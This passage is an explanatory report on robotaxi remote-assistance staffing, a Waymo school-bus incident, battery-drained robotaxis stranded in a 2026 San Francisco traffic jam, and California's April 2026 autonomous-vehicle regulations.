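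The number of staff needed also depends on how often cars ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose that figure. More staff would not remove every risk, because people give wrong answers too. The report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

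In July 2026, robotaxis idling in holiday gridlock used up their batteries and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Ample charge for an ordinary trip is a poor reserve against a delay that drains many cars at once.

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. The state can also limit the size of a company's fleet. Companies must report when a car gets stuck in traffic and a person has to drive it away, and whether several of their cars were stuck at the same time, according to the California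 Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The state had been drafting the rules since 2024, so the blackout was not their only cause. The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency workers, so a company could meet it while taking much longer to answer requests from its own cars.
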